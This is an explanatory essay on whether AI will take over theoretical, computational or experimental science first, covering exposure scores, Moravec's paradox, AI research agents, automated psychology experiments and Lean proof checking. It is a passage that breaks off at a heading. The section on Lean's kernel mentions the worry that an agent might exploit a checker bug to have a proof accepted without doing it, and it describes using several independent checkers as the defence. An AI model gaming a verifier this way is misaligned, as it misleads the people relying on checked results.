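# Which sciences AI is likely to displace first: theoretical work, experimental work and tacit knowledge

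## What it means for AI to displace a science

Artificial intelligence (AI) displaces a science when it takes over the work that people in the field used to do, first by finding the results and then, perhaps, by replacing people in paid jobs. A common claim is that AI will take over research done with text and symbols, such as mathematics and theoretical physics, before laboratory research, such as cell biology and chemistry, because experiments need hands and instruments, as well as skills that nobody has written down.

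In January 2026, Jared Kaplan, a former theoretical physicist who co-founded the AI company Anthropic, gave about a 50% chance that AI would mostly replace theoretical physicists in "two or three years". He was speaking to Wolchover (2026) in an interview for *Is Particle Physics Dead, Dying, or Just Hard?* He also expected that in ten years AI, not people, would be building particle colliders. Cari Cesarotti, a postdoctoral fellow in the theory group at the CERN laboratory, was sceptical, pointing to the mistakes chatbots make and to physics students who rely on them too much. Judging either view requires knowing what a physicist's work involves and what "replace" means.

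### Theoretical, computational and experimental work

Theoretical work is research done by reading, reasoning, calculating and proving, without handling physical things. The Harvard theorist Matthew Schwartz, in an essay for Anthropic, describes it as symbolic work, "manipulating mathematical expressions rather than numerical data". Experimental work gets its results by manipulating and measuring physical things. In biology and chemistry, much of it is bench work, which means handling cells, liquids and chemicals by hand in a wet lab. Computational work has something of both. A researcher who simulates a galaxy or trains a machine-learning model tries things to see what happens, as an experimenter does, but does so on a computer without handling anything physical.

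Few scientists do only one of these kinds of work. The physicist Schwichtenberg divides experimental physicists into those who build experiments and those who analyse the data, and the analysts may rarely touch the apparatus. At ATLAS, a large detector at CERN's collider, physicists reconstruct particles from the output of hundreds of millions of electronic channels. Demers, a Yale physicist on the experiment, told Quanta Magazine (2026) that the data can be difficult to format correctly, and that a coding assistant can now write the first draft of the software that reads it.

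The pandemic gave a rough measure of which fields depend on access to research buildings. *Quantifying the Immediate Effects of the COVID-19 Pandemic on Scientists* (Myers, Tham and colleagues, 2020) reports an April 2020 survey of about 4,500 lead researchers in the United States and Europe, 91% of whom said their institution had closed to non-essential staff. Research time had fallen by 30 to 40% in biochemistry, biology and chemistry, and had fallen least in mathematics, statistics, computer science and economics. Differences in who works in each field explained part of the gap (having a child under five was associated with a 15.8% larger drop), but a difference between bench fields and theoretical or computational ones remained after adjusting for this.

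Research is also only part of a scientist's job, and how large a part depends on rank. *Ingen uke er gjennomsnittlig* ("No week is average"), by Gunnes and Wendt (2025) for Statistics Norway, found that professors work 46 to 47 hours a week and spend 29% of that time on research and another 8% applying for research money. Research fellows, who are mostly doctoral candidates, spend 68% on research. In *New Facts and Data about Professors and their Research*, by Myers, Tham and colleagues (2023), American professors at research-heavy universities said they expect to work about 50 hours a week. *Productivity Beliefs and Efficiency in Science* (2025), which draws on the same survey, puts research at about 18.5 of those hours. Research time also varies a lot over the year. Shallit (2013), a computer scientist and number theorist, wrote that in terms without teaching he sometimes manages 20, 30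 or 40 hours of research a week.

The table shows a hypothetical week for three invented junior researchers. Each works 45 hours and spends 30 of them on research, close to the share for research fellows in Norway. The other 15 hours go to teaching, seminars and administration.

| Research task (hours a week) | Mathematician | Theoretical physicist | Cell biologist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, finding out what others know | 7 | 6 | 3 |
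| Planning: choosing a conjecture, a model or an experiment | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Calculating, deriving, proving | 13 | 9 | 0 |
| Writing code and analysing data | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| Bench work: growing cells, preparing samples, running instruments | 0 | 0 | 17 |
| Writing up and checking | 6 | 6 | 3 |

A mathematician looks for an existing proof of a lemma (a small result on the way to a larger one), doesn't find one, and spends most of three days on failed but instructive attempts to prove it. A theoretical physicist decides which effects are small enough to ignore, works out the consequences by hand and with algebra software, and runs a numerical check against published data. A cell biologist feeds cells on Monday and Wednesday to keep them alive, treats some of them with a drug, stains them, photographs them under a microscope and counts them. If a dish is contaminated, the biologist has to start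 the week's work again.

Real biologists' weeks look broadly similar. In *A Week in a Scientist's Life*, an undated poll of 347 readers of The Scientist, respondents averaged 52 hours a week and spent more than half of that time performing experiments, writing and reading.

### Exposure, automation and displacement

The AI discussed here is mostly language models, programs that learn from an enormous body of text to predict what comes next. After further training, they can answer questions, write code and solve problems. An agent is a language model with tools, such as web search and the ability to run code, that works through a task in many steps and changes its plan when a step fails. In *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, King (2026) distinguishes these systems from automated laboratories, in which robots run experiments and software chooses the next ones. An agent can carry out a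 whole computational project without contact with the physical world.

Exposure is the share of an occupation's tasks that current AI could do or greatly speed up, whether or not anyone uses it that way. The usual measure comes from Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*. A task counts as exposed if AI could at least halve the time a person needs for it, at equal quality. In their main measure a task scores 1 if a language model alone could do this, ½ if it would take extra software built around the model, and 0 otherwise. Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Who Counts as Exposed?*, keep the threshold, apply it to a 2026 agent instead of a 2023 chatbot, and weight each task by the time it takes:

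exposure = the sum, over all tasks, of (share of working time × score)

Under their rules, a task that is mainly physical work scores 0. Suppose that for the cell biologist in the table, reading, planning and writing score 1, and data analysis scores ½ because the AI would need a connection to the laboratory's own image files. The research week then has an exposure of (3 + 3 + 3 + 2) ÷ 30, or about 0.37. The mathematician and the theoretical physicist have no bench hours, so they could score 1 under these rules.

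Published exposure scores follow roughly the same pattern. When Eloundou and colleagues had GPT-4 rate occupations in 2023, it rated mathematicians 100% exposed. Human raters gave mathematicians that score only when they fully counted software that nobody had yet built. Manual work was hardly exposed. Computational jobs also score high: *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) gives 0.725 for bioinformatics scientists and 0.750 for data scientists. But it gives 0.600 to both research computer scientists and biomedical engineers, so the scores don't depend only on whether a job involves hands-on work.

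These counts also depend on how much credit the index gives to tasks that need extra software. In the version that Mouchel and colleagues fit to actual AI use, 8.6 million American workers are in occupations scoring above 0.5 if those tasks get no credit, and 45.0 million if they get full credit. How much credit to give is a judgement call that no data can settle.

Exposure is about what could happen, whereas automation is a machine actually doing a task that a person used to do. Automation can lag far behind exposure. *Beyond the Desk* (2026) found that scientists in physical fields use AI at their desks but hardly at all in the laboratory or during fieldwork.

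Displacement means people losing their role. High exposure to AI doesn't necessarily cause it, partly because cheaper work can attract more customers, a possibility that *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) raises as the Jevons paradox. *Do AI Activity Indices Really Measure AI Activity?* (2026) reports that, across nine broad groups of occupations, employment grew faster in the more exposed groups. Other tests in the paper give weak evidence of the opposite.

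Theoretical physics could be wholly exposed to AI and lose no jobs. *The Timeline for Replacing Theorists Is Not Technological* (2026), a post on the physics blog 4gravitons, assumes for the sake of argument that an AI could reliably write papers that physicists find as insightful and trustworthy as those of Edward Witten, one of the most admired theorists alive. Witten wouldn't lose his job to it, since he is retired. Universities have money set aside for hiring people, and they spend it on whatever their current researchers find promising. They also like to hire people who win grants, and an AI can't apply for one.

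"Displacement" can mean two things, and one can happen without the other. People are displaced from discovery when a field no longer needs them to find its results, and from employment when nobody pays them to work in it any more. An AI could displace people from discovery and leave every job in place. Kaplan's forecast was also about discovery, at least as he explained it to Wolchover. He predicted that AI would write papers as good as those of the leading theorists, "pretty autonomously".

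4gravitons describes two ways AI could displace physicists from discovery. Physicists might hand most of their own work to AI, and how quickly they did so would depend on whether hiring committees reward it and whether a subfield bans it. Or outsiders with money and an AI might fill the field with so many good papers that physicists have nothing left they want to do. Either would happen one subfield at a time. Physicists could also lose their jobs without being displaced from discovery, because people who already want to cut a budget can cite AI as the reason long before it is any good at physics.

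### The claim as an argument

Musslick, Bartlett and colleagues (2024), in *Automating the Practice of Science*, list four things that make a scientific task hard to automate: scattered or unreliable inputs, a search too large to compute, a need for complicated hardware, and a goal too subjective to specify for a machine. The hardware problem is an instance of Moravec's paradox, the observation that movement and perception are often harder to automate than reasoning. People who expect AI to displace theory first assume that theoretical work has good inputs and clear goals, and that the need for hardware will continue to hold back the automation of experimental work.

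1. Today's AI learns best where there is a large written record and cheap, automatic feedback. This would be false if AI learned about as well in fields with thin records and slow, expensive feedback.
2. Theoretical work is mostly reading, reasoning and writing, and its results can be checked without touching the world. This would be false if the heart of the work were something else, such as knowing which questions to ask, or if only an experiment could show whether a result was right.
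3. Experimental work also needs hands, instruments and tacit knowledge, meaning what a skilled person knows how to do but has not written down, or cannot. This would be false if a newcomer with good written instructions could get the same results as an expert.
4. Robots and data will not remove those needs soon. This would be false if automated laboratories took over most bench work within a few years, or if predictions from existing data became good enough to replace the measurements.

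Therefore AI will displace theoretical fields before experimental ones.

Physicists already argue about whether theory is mostly reading, reasoning and writing. *Is ‘vibe physics’ the future?* (Chua, 2026) describes a session at a March 2026 American Physical Society meeting where Schwartz predicted that language models would surpass human intelligence within five years. Matthew Ginsberg of Google DeepMind, speaking for himself, answered that asking questions is the essence of being a good physicist and is so far entirely a human skill. Yet both thought AI might learn to ask good questions within the next decade.

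The premise about checking fits mathematics more easily than physics because, as King points out, proof establishes a mathematical claim, whereas a theory in physics is a claim about nature. King's list of what people still do better than machines would help each side. It includes physical grounding and tacit experimental understanding, but also the ability to tell important questions from merely tractable ones.

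The argument doesn't explicitly cover computational work, but its premises imply that such work belongs with theory, because a program returns its result automatically, without manual lab work. The argument also includes no dates, so it would be equally correct if AI displaced cell biology one year after mathematics or fifty years after.

The argument is also about discovery, so a conclusion about jobs would need a fifth premise, that universities and funders will stop paying people to find what a machine can find. 4gravitons rejects that premise for theoretical physics.

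## Why work on text and symbols is easier for AI to take over

The argument's first premise is that today's AI learns best where there is a large written record and cheap, automatic feedback. Part of this idea predates language models. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that it is fairly easy to make a computer match an adult at checkers or on an intelligence test, but difficult or impossible to give it "the skills of a one-year-old when it comes to perception and mobility". This contrast is now called Moravec's paradox. In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, published in AI as Normal Technology, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan illustrates it with a chess-playing robot, which finds it harder to pick up a piece than to work out a move that beats a grandmaster.

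### Moravec's paradox

Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, estimated the brain's computing power in MIPS, or millions of computer instructions per second. A robot's vision program needs about 100 instructions to detect one edge or one movement. The human retina makes about a million such detections ten times a second, so matching it takes about 1,000 MIPS. The whole brain is roughly 100,000 times as large as the retina, which puts it at 100 million MIPS. Yet a person doing general-purpose calculation manages less than a millionth of one MIPS. People can use almost none of the brain's power for seeing and moving to do arithmetic, so even a weak computer is better at it.

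Chess falls somewhere in between. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had the equivalent of about 3 million MIPS for chess, a thirtieth of Moravec's figure for the brain. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov, probably the best player ever, could apply about a thirtieth of his brain's power to the game. In *Ripples and Puddles*, Moravec (2000) compared calculation to small ripples on a deep, turbulent pool, which show only when the water is calm. A machine built for calculation doesn't need the brain's other abilities.

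In his 1998 article, Moravec also pictures computers as a flood rising over a landscape of human abilities. Arithmetic and rote memorisation lie in the lowlands, theorem proving and chess in the foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks. The water had already reached the foothills. In 1996 a program called EQP ran for five weeks on a 50-MIPS computer and proved a conjecture in algebra that mathematicians had failed to prove for sixty years. Moravec expected the flood to cover the peaks too within another half century, so he thought manual work would be safe for longer, but not permanently.

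The order has held up well for theorem proving and hand-eye coordination, but less well for social interaction, since chatbots could hold a fluent conversation before robots had anything like human dexterity.

Narayanan rejects Moravec's paradox altogether and, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (2026), regards it as more a statement of AI technologists' values than of fact. The paradox's famous examples are a selection, because nobody writes articles about tasks that are easy for both people and computers, such as telling which of two short numbers is larger, or hard for both, such as forecasting next year's share prices. Leaving those tasks out makes it seem that what is hard for people is easy for machines, and vice versa, whether or not that is generally true. So it would be a mistake to infer that AI will master a science early simply because people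 find it difficult. That prediction needs an explanation of why particular kinds of work are easy for machines.

### Erdil's forecast

*Moravec's paradox and its implications* (Erdil, 2024) explained why some skills are harder for AI to reproduce and used that explanation to predict which tasks AI would automate first. Moravec had suggested that older skills are harder to reproduce because evolution has had longer to perfect them. Erdil, then a researcher at the research group Epoch AI, thought this was incomplete because basic communication is also old, yet computers exchange information far faster than people do.

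His own explanation starts with the genome, which holds about 400 megabytes of information. Recording the strengths of the brain's roughly 100 trillion connections would take about 100 terabytes, or 250,000 times as much. The genome therefore can't specify what an adult brain knows. It can supply a design, some instincts and a method of learning, and the person has to learn the rest.

Erdil then compares a human upbringing with the training of an AI model. The brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ operations a second, or 10²³ to 10²⁵ over the roughly one billion seconds before age 30. By 2024 the leading AI models were trained with at least that much computation and far more data. If people were still better at some things, he reasons, the brain must have better algorithms for them. Evolution would have found its best algorithms for very old skills that mattered greatly to survival and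 reproduction, such as seeing and moving. General reasoning is too recent, and being good at communication gave an individual little advantage while everyone else was bad at it.

This also suggests why the paradox surprises people. People differ little in skills that evolution has shaped for a long time, but in mathematical research one person could easily be ten times as productive as another. People tend to call a task hard when the best are far ahead of the rest, and those are the tasks evolution has shaped least. Erdil concluded that, for equal amounts of training, AI should automate a task sooner when the gap between the median person and the best is wider.

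His list starts with "the abstract reasoning parts of math and scientific research", including AI research, followed by software engineering, writing novels, composing music and much of high-level management. He expected work that demands dexterity, such as that of surgeons, plumbers and car mechanics, to take longer to automate. He thought working in person wasn't enough to protect a job, because teachers and pharmacists work in person without needing much dexterity.

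Erdil calls the picture speculative, and his argument for it is partly circular. Part of his evidence that evolution found superior algorithms for perception is that AI was poor at such tasks, which is what he wants to explain. He concedes that this evidence is not decisive. His prediction is also about parts of research, so for a cell biologist it would cover the planning and reading but not the 17 hours at the bench in the hypothetical week above.

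Erdil saw one obstacle to automating research, a shortage of good data. Scientific papers are plentiful, but they usually present the finished argument and leave out the failed attempts that led to it. He thought that paying people to produce data, along with using computer-generated data, would probably make up the shortage.

### Records, attempts and rewards

Language models first learn from text that includes textbooks, papers, proofs and computer code. Developers then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem many times, each attempt receives a score, and training makes successful attempts more likely. Problems that a program can score, such as writing a proof that a computer can check, are ideal for this kind of training.

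Training an AI takes much longer when each attempt is a physical experiment. Suppose a model needs 10,000 scored attempts to learn a skill and can make 100 at once. If each attempt takes a minute to run and score on a computer, training takes 100 minutes. If each is a cell experiment that takes five days, training takes 500 days. Even a failed experiment uses up incubator space and materials, including cells that somebody has to buy, while a failed proof uses only a little electricity.

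Physical handling also has no record comparable to the body of written text. People have been writing down proofs for more than two thousand years, but hardly anyone has recorded the forces and finger movements used in loosening cells from a dish. Robots can collect such data, but only as fast as they move.

Some of this disadvantage is shrinking. Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Jack Clark, describes garment-folding robots that succeeded 99.1% of the time, with 778 successful folds across nine types of garment. Their developers first trained a strong general model, which could then learn a new behaviour from a single demonstration. This training also helped the robots apply what they learned from a small amount of the developers' own data in new places. General training on text similarly made it possible to teach language models specialised tasks with few examples. However, the robots'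 remaining failures appeared only after the developers had run them repeatedly in the real world, so the final gains in reliability still require slow physical trials.

Occasional failures also matter little when a robot folds clothes. At a 99.1% success rate, it fails about once in 110 tries. A laboratory procedure with 100 steps, each equally reliable and with no chance to recover from a mistake, would succeed only about 40% of the time.

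### What exposure scores can and can't show

Economists have tried to turn ideas like these into scores for whole occupations. The measure by Eloundou and colleagues depends on what AI could do in 2023, so it becomes outdated as AI improves. Schaal (2025), in *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*, tried to avoid this by scoring features that should make a task easy or hard for any AI. He took four from Erdil's essay and related work: how much people's performance varies, how much data there is, how much tacit knowledge the task needs, and whether the brain has better algorithms for it than a neural network does.

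Schaal gave three language models (GPT o4-mini, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash) more than 19,000 task descriptions from O\*NET, a US government database of occupations. The models scored each task from 0 to 2 on each of the four features. An occupation's exposure is the average of its tasks' scores, and tasks that O\*NET lists as core count twice.

Of Schaal's ten broad job categories, management, STEM and the sciences were rated the most exposed, and maintenance, agriculture and construction the least. This matches Erdil's forecast but is weak evidence for it, because the models were rating tasks on Erdil's factors and their instructions gave debugging software as an example of a task with abundant data. Schaal acknowledges that such examples may have pushed the scores in the expected direction, and that checking the scores against human ratings would make them more credible.

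The scores are least reliable for technicians, whose jobs matter most here. Gemini rated nearly every job with "technician" in its title as much more exposed to AI than the other two models did, including biological technicians and histology technicians, who prepare tissue for the microscope. It also scored only about 60% of the tasks. The other two models agreed fairly closely, with a correlation of 0.81 (where 1 is perfect agreement), while Gemini's correlation with GPT o4-mini was 0.60.

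Schaal also ranks "Sciences" as a single category, so a high score for it doesn't show that mathematics is more exposed than cell biology. Data on actual use help a little. Schaal cites a study of Microsoft's Bing Copilot chatbot in which use across occupations correlated at more than 0.7 with the index by Eloundou and colleagues. But that correlation is across occupations in general. For scientists in particular, the best evidence is still the gap that *Beyond the Desk* found between desk and laboratory work.

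Earlier rankings are a reason for caution about all of these. Schaal's scores correlate negatively with three well-known indices from before language models. For one of these, published in 2013, Frey and Osborne assumed that programmers would have to plan explicitly for every contingency. Later AI avoided that need by learning from unlabelled data, as Erdil points out in Epoch AI's *What AI can currently do is not the story*. A ranking that depends on today's shortage of data about physical handling could go out of date in the same way.

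### Experiments without a laboratory

If the premise is right, AI should also be taking over computational work, where the experiments run on a computer, and AI research is a good test of this.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimated how often the company's agents finish the research tasks its staff give them. In October, agents working without human help finished 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%.

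These are shares of the tasks that researchers chose to delegate, and OpenAI cautioned that their choices may have changed. As people learn what an agent does well, they will give it more of those tasks, and its success rate will rise even if the agent hasn't improved.

The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) also reports an estimate from Anthropic that comes closer to measuring AI's share of all the work. Anthropic estimated that its model, Claude, led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February, with tasks weighted by the time a person would need. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervised. Claude itself provided some of the ratings behind the figure.

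METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8. It judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration. The assessment wasn't a controlled experiment, and Anthropic had redacted much of the evidence that METR found most informative.

The amount of work agents do has also grown quickly. In June 2026, OpenAI's agents were still putting in less effort than its human staff, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. By October, The Rundown AI reports, the average researcher had agents running for the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour days every day. In interviews, though, OpenAI's researchers complained about the agents' research judgement and about "AI slop". They credited people with the GPT-6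 Astra ideas they discussed, but said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped produce key insights for a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that the human edge in ideas would last.

AI is well on its way into an experimental field, where it is doing experiments as well as calculations. Automating psychology is a further step, because its experiments need people. *Automating the science of mind using agent-driven theory discovery and experimentation* (Prystawski, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) presents Auto-Psych, a system in which agents write theories of how people think, design experiments to tell the theories apart, recruit participants online and analyse their answers.

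One of its topics was which sequences of coin flips look random to people. A fair coin is equally likely to give HTHTHTHT and HTTHHHTH, but the second looks more random. Each theory is a short program that predicts how often people will choose one sequence over another, and the system began with four theories from the literature. It then looked for the pairs of sequences that would best separate the theories, using a measure called expected information gain. When there are two possible answers and all the theories start out equally likely:

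expected information gain = H(average prediction) − average of H(each theory's prediction)

Here H is the uncertainty of a yes-or-no answer in bits, which is 1 for a 50:50 question and 0 when the answer is certain. Suppose one theory predicts that 90% of people will pick the first sequence and another predicts 10%. The average prediction is 50%, which has an uncertainty of 1 bit, while each theory's own prediction has an uncertainty of 0.47 bits, so the gain is 0.53 bits per answer. If both theories predict 90%, the gain is zero and asking the question would waste money.

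The system put its chosen questions on a web page and recruited participants through Prolific, a platform that pays people to take part in studies. One agent then looked for patterns in the answers that the best theory had missed, another wrote new theories to explain them, and the cycle repeated. In the coin-flip study, 359 people made 23,104 choices, and each of three separate runs produced a theory that predicted the choices much better than the four theories from the literature. The best one allowed for people differing in how often they think a random sequence should switch between heads and tails.

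A second topic was how listeners work out which object a speaker means. The researchers ran a follow-up experiment with 1,108 participants, having registered the analysis in advance, and two of the three theories that the system had discovered beat the best existing one. For a third topic, they used only 272,700 answers that other researchers had already collected, and the system again found a better theory.

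This is a small but real case of AI carrying out an experimental science from theory to data and back. The researchers still chose the topics, supplied the opening theories, gave the agents strict templates for the experiments and obtained ethical approval. They chose topics that suit the method, with simple stimuli and theories that were already easy to write as programs. The winning theories were complicated. The one for coin flips had 17 parameters for the whole group and six more for each participant, whereas no earlier theory had more than seven. Removing some of the new theory's parameters made little difference, but removing many made the predictions worse. Prystawski and colleagues accept that theories like this may predict people's answers well and still fail to give psychologists a satisfying explanation.

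Much of social science is harder to automate in this way. Zhang (2026), in *Vibe Researching as Wolf Coming*, sorts a sociologist's tasks by how fully a person can write them down as rules and how much tacit knowledge they need. He argues that every stage of a project has some tasks to delegate and some to keep. In a literature review, for example, his own system for Claude checks that each cited work exists by searching the researcher's library and then public databases. Seeing which gap in the literature is worth filling is much harder to write down as rules.

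Zhang thinks agents are strong on speed, coverage and method but struggle with original theory and knowledge of the field. His paper is a conceptual framework built around a tool he uses himself, so it explains where agents might struggle but doesn't measure it.

### Digital and physical work

These cases suggest that how easily AI can take over research might depend on whether the work is digital or physical rather than on whether it is theoretical or experimental. The table compares five kinds of research, with rough waiting times.

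| Research | How an attempt begins | Usual wait for a result | How one judges success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proving a lemma | An agent writes a proof | Seconds to minutes, if a computer checks it | The computer accepts or rejects it |
| Improving a machine-learning model | An agent starts a program | Minutes to weeks | A score on test data |
| Online psychology | An agent posts a study | Hours to days | How well a theory predicts new answers |
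| Interviews for a field study | Someone finds people and wins their trust | Weeks to months | Largely by judgement |
| Testing a drug on cells | A person or robot handles the cells | Days | Measurements, with repeats |

An agent can begin any of the first three through software, though only the first is theory. The drug test usually has a clearer outcome than the interviews, so the limits on AI there are the physical handling and the wait. For the interviews, the limits are mostly trust and judgement. The same division can exist within a single field. Prystawski and colleagues, for example, suggest using a system like theirs to compare theories before paying for more expensive physiological or neural measurements.

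Large training runs can take weeks, so an agent doing AI research may have fewer chances to learn from its mistakes than one proving theorems. Prystawski and colleagues describe the wait for results as a major bottleneck even for experiments that run entirely on a computer.

Work can be hard for AI to take over even if it is entirely digital and has a large written record. EconoTimes reports that between August and mid-October 2026, OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of the tasks that involved watching training runs for problems but on only 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve finished models. Both kinds of work happen entirely on computers, and code has one of the largest written records of all.

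In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam compares forecasts based on METR's benchmark with data from inside OpenAI and Google. The benchmark measures how long a task a model can complete, counted in the time a person would need. At an 80% success rate, benchmark-based estimates for the same models were 33 times as long as the tasks OpenAI's agents could manage at work, and 41 times as long as those Google's agents could manage. Some of that gap may come from differences in how people chose and graded the tasks. But the premise about feedback would also predict a large gap, because benchmark tasks come with a clear goal and a way to score the answer, and everyday research often has neither.

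The premise therefore holds, but it supports a somewhat different order from the usual one. Simulation, machine learning and some online psychology belong near the front with mathematics, while theoretical work whose quality only an expert can judge belongs further back. The usual order was even reversed in social science. According to Zhang's history of the field's automation, web scraping and online surveys automated much of the data collection in the 2000s, about twenty years before AI began to take over the reasoning.

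## Mathematics: answers a computer can check

An answer is checkable if someone can easily and reliably tell whether it is correct, ideally with a computer. Finding the answer may still be hard. Splitting a 300-digit number into its two prime factors can take an enormous amount of computing, but a laptop can check proposed factors by multiplying them in a fraction of a second.

An easy check helps AI during training because it supplies the score that reinforcement learning needs. Google DeepMind trained AlphaProof by having it attempt proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step, and rewarding it whenever Lean accepted one. AlphaProof reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, and Nature published the work in November 2025, according to the timeline on Lean's website.

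Automatic checking is also useful after training, to filter the model's output. Suppose a model finds a correct proof of some theorem in one of every 1,000 attempts. The chance that 5,000 attempts include at least one correct proof is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 99.3%. An automatic checker can find that proof without anyone reading the others. If there is no checker, a mathematician has to read thousands of wrong proofs, many of them plausible, and may accept one of them.

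### Lean and the proof loop

Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. People could in theory do this by hand, but there are far too many steps. Lean is one of the languages used to write such proofs. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, says he uses it mainly because of Mathlib, a large library of mathematics that Lean has already verified.

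The theorem that the sum of two even numbers is even shows how an AI works with Lean. Mathlib calls a number even if it equals r + r for some number r. An AI's first attempt might look like this:

```
theorem even_sum (a b : ℕ) (ha : Even a) (hb : Even b) :
    Even (a + b) := by
  obtain ⟨m, hm⟩ := ha
  obtain ⟨n, hn⟩ := hb
  exact ⟨m, by omega⟩
```

1. **Statement.** The first two lines state the theorem: if a and b are natural numbers and both are even, then a + b is even.
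2. **Attempted proof.** The next two lines use the assumptions to get a number m with a = m + m and a number n with b = n + n. The last line proposes m as the number whose double is a + b, and asks `omega`, a routine for simple arithmetic, to confirm it.
3. **Check.** Lean runs the proof. To accept it, `omega` would have to show that a + b = m + m, which is true only when b is zero.
4. **Error.** Lean reports that `omega` could not prove the goal, and on which line.
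5. **New attempt.** The AI replaces the last line with `exact ⟨m + n, by omega⟩`. Now the goal is a + b = (m + n) + (m + n), which follows from the assumptions, and Lean accepts the proof.

A research proof may need thousands of small results like this one, and an agent can run the loop on each. Lean catches each mistake at once, so the agent repeats only the step that failed, and small errors don't add up as they did in the hypothetical 100-step laboratory procedure. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) expect AIs to routinely check formal proofs as they go and discard bad reasoning automatically.

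Until recently, though, a computer could easily check a proof only after people had spent a very long time writing it in Lean. AI can now do this writing. In September 2026 an Anthropic model finished a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Andrew Wiles had proved in the 1990s. It wrote 13 million lines in 11 days. According to *FLT* (2026), a post on the Lean blog Xena, this was the last theorem outstanding on a 20-year-old list of 100 formalization challenges.

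The physicist Adam Frank argues in *What Does AI Solving Hard Math Problems Really Mean?* (2026) that mathematics "was always going to be susceptible" to machines that are good at applying rules, because it runs on formal rules, as chess does. Those rules explain why a computer can check a proof, but not how it finds one. Lean is more than ten years old, and for most of that time it checked proofs that people had found.

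Lean checks proofs with a small program called the kernel, and a bug there could let a false proof through. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a spike of such bugs in 2026, as AI models became good at finding them. Some people worried that an agent might exploit a bug instead of doing the proof, though Breitner, who works on Lean, had not seen one try without being asked. The usual safeguard is to run a proof through several checkers written by different programmers, because they are unlikely to share a bug. Breitner's checker, con-leche, comes with a formal proof that it can't accept a false proof.

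### From contest problems to the Navier–Stokes equations

In September 2025, Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, wrote that AI could help an expert get unstuck but almost certainly couldn't write a whole research paper (quoted in Willison, 2025). By January 2026, a system called AxiomProver had solved 8 of the 12 problems in the Putnam competition, a difficult contest for undergraduates, according to Lean's timeline.

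The First Proof challenge of February 2026 was closer to research. A group of mathematicians posted ten problems whose solutions they had not yet published. Google DeepMind reported that most experts judged that its agent, Aletheia, had solved six of them, though they disagreed about one of the six. The proofs were in ordinary mathematical prose, so experts had to read them to check them.

FrontierMath, a benchmark from Epoch AI, avoids that by asking for answers that a program can check. When its hardest level, Tier 4, launched in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version in September 2026, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* But a correct final answer is weaker evidence than a proof, because a model can reach it without justifying every step.

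In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart, and conjectured that the number grows barely faster than n. Aaronson (2026), in *Dispatches from the possibly last days of human relevance*, reports that an OpenAI model disproved this well-known conjecture in May 2026 with an arrangement that has n¹⁺ᵋ such pairs, where ε is about 10⁻³⁸. Shortly afterwards the mathematician Will Sawin improved the exponent to about 1.014.

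The Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, attracted far more attention. One of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million, is to determine whether a smooth three-dimensional flow governed by these equations can break down in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, published on 8 September 2026, proved that it can. An internal OpenAI system found the proof.

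According to OpenAI's account, which Willison (2026) quotes at length, the company launched its agents on 1 September after hearing rumours that somebody had solved two Millennium problems. The agents had a proof about 88 hours later, after sending 2.7 million messages and producing about 130 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Translating the proof into Lean and checking it took another 17 hours. Willison estimates that the whole effort, which covered every open Millennium problem and a few others, would have cost $15 million at OpenAI's public prices.

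In this case Lean checked a finished proof, and people had already found a promising route. Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, says everyone agrees that the work built on an approach developed by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had spent almost a year on the problem with help from AI models, including OpenAI's. OpenAI denied looking at their work but said it couldn't rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products had helped improve its models. OpenAI's proof also covered only a fluid pushed by a smooth outside force. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a stronger solution on 20 November.

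On 6 October OpenAI published hundreds of results at once. Aaronson (2026) counted 372 in *The Mathocalypse*. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), written a month later, gives a total of 722 papers, about 45% of them with some Lean code. By then OpenAI's authors had withdrawn three papers, none with a Lean proof, because of a sign error. According to Kasirzadeh (2026), in *A New Dawn For Mathematical Progress*, an AI solved another Millennium problem on 26 October.

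### The Riemann hypothesis

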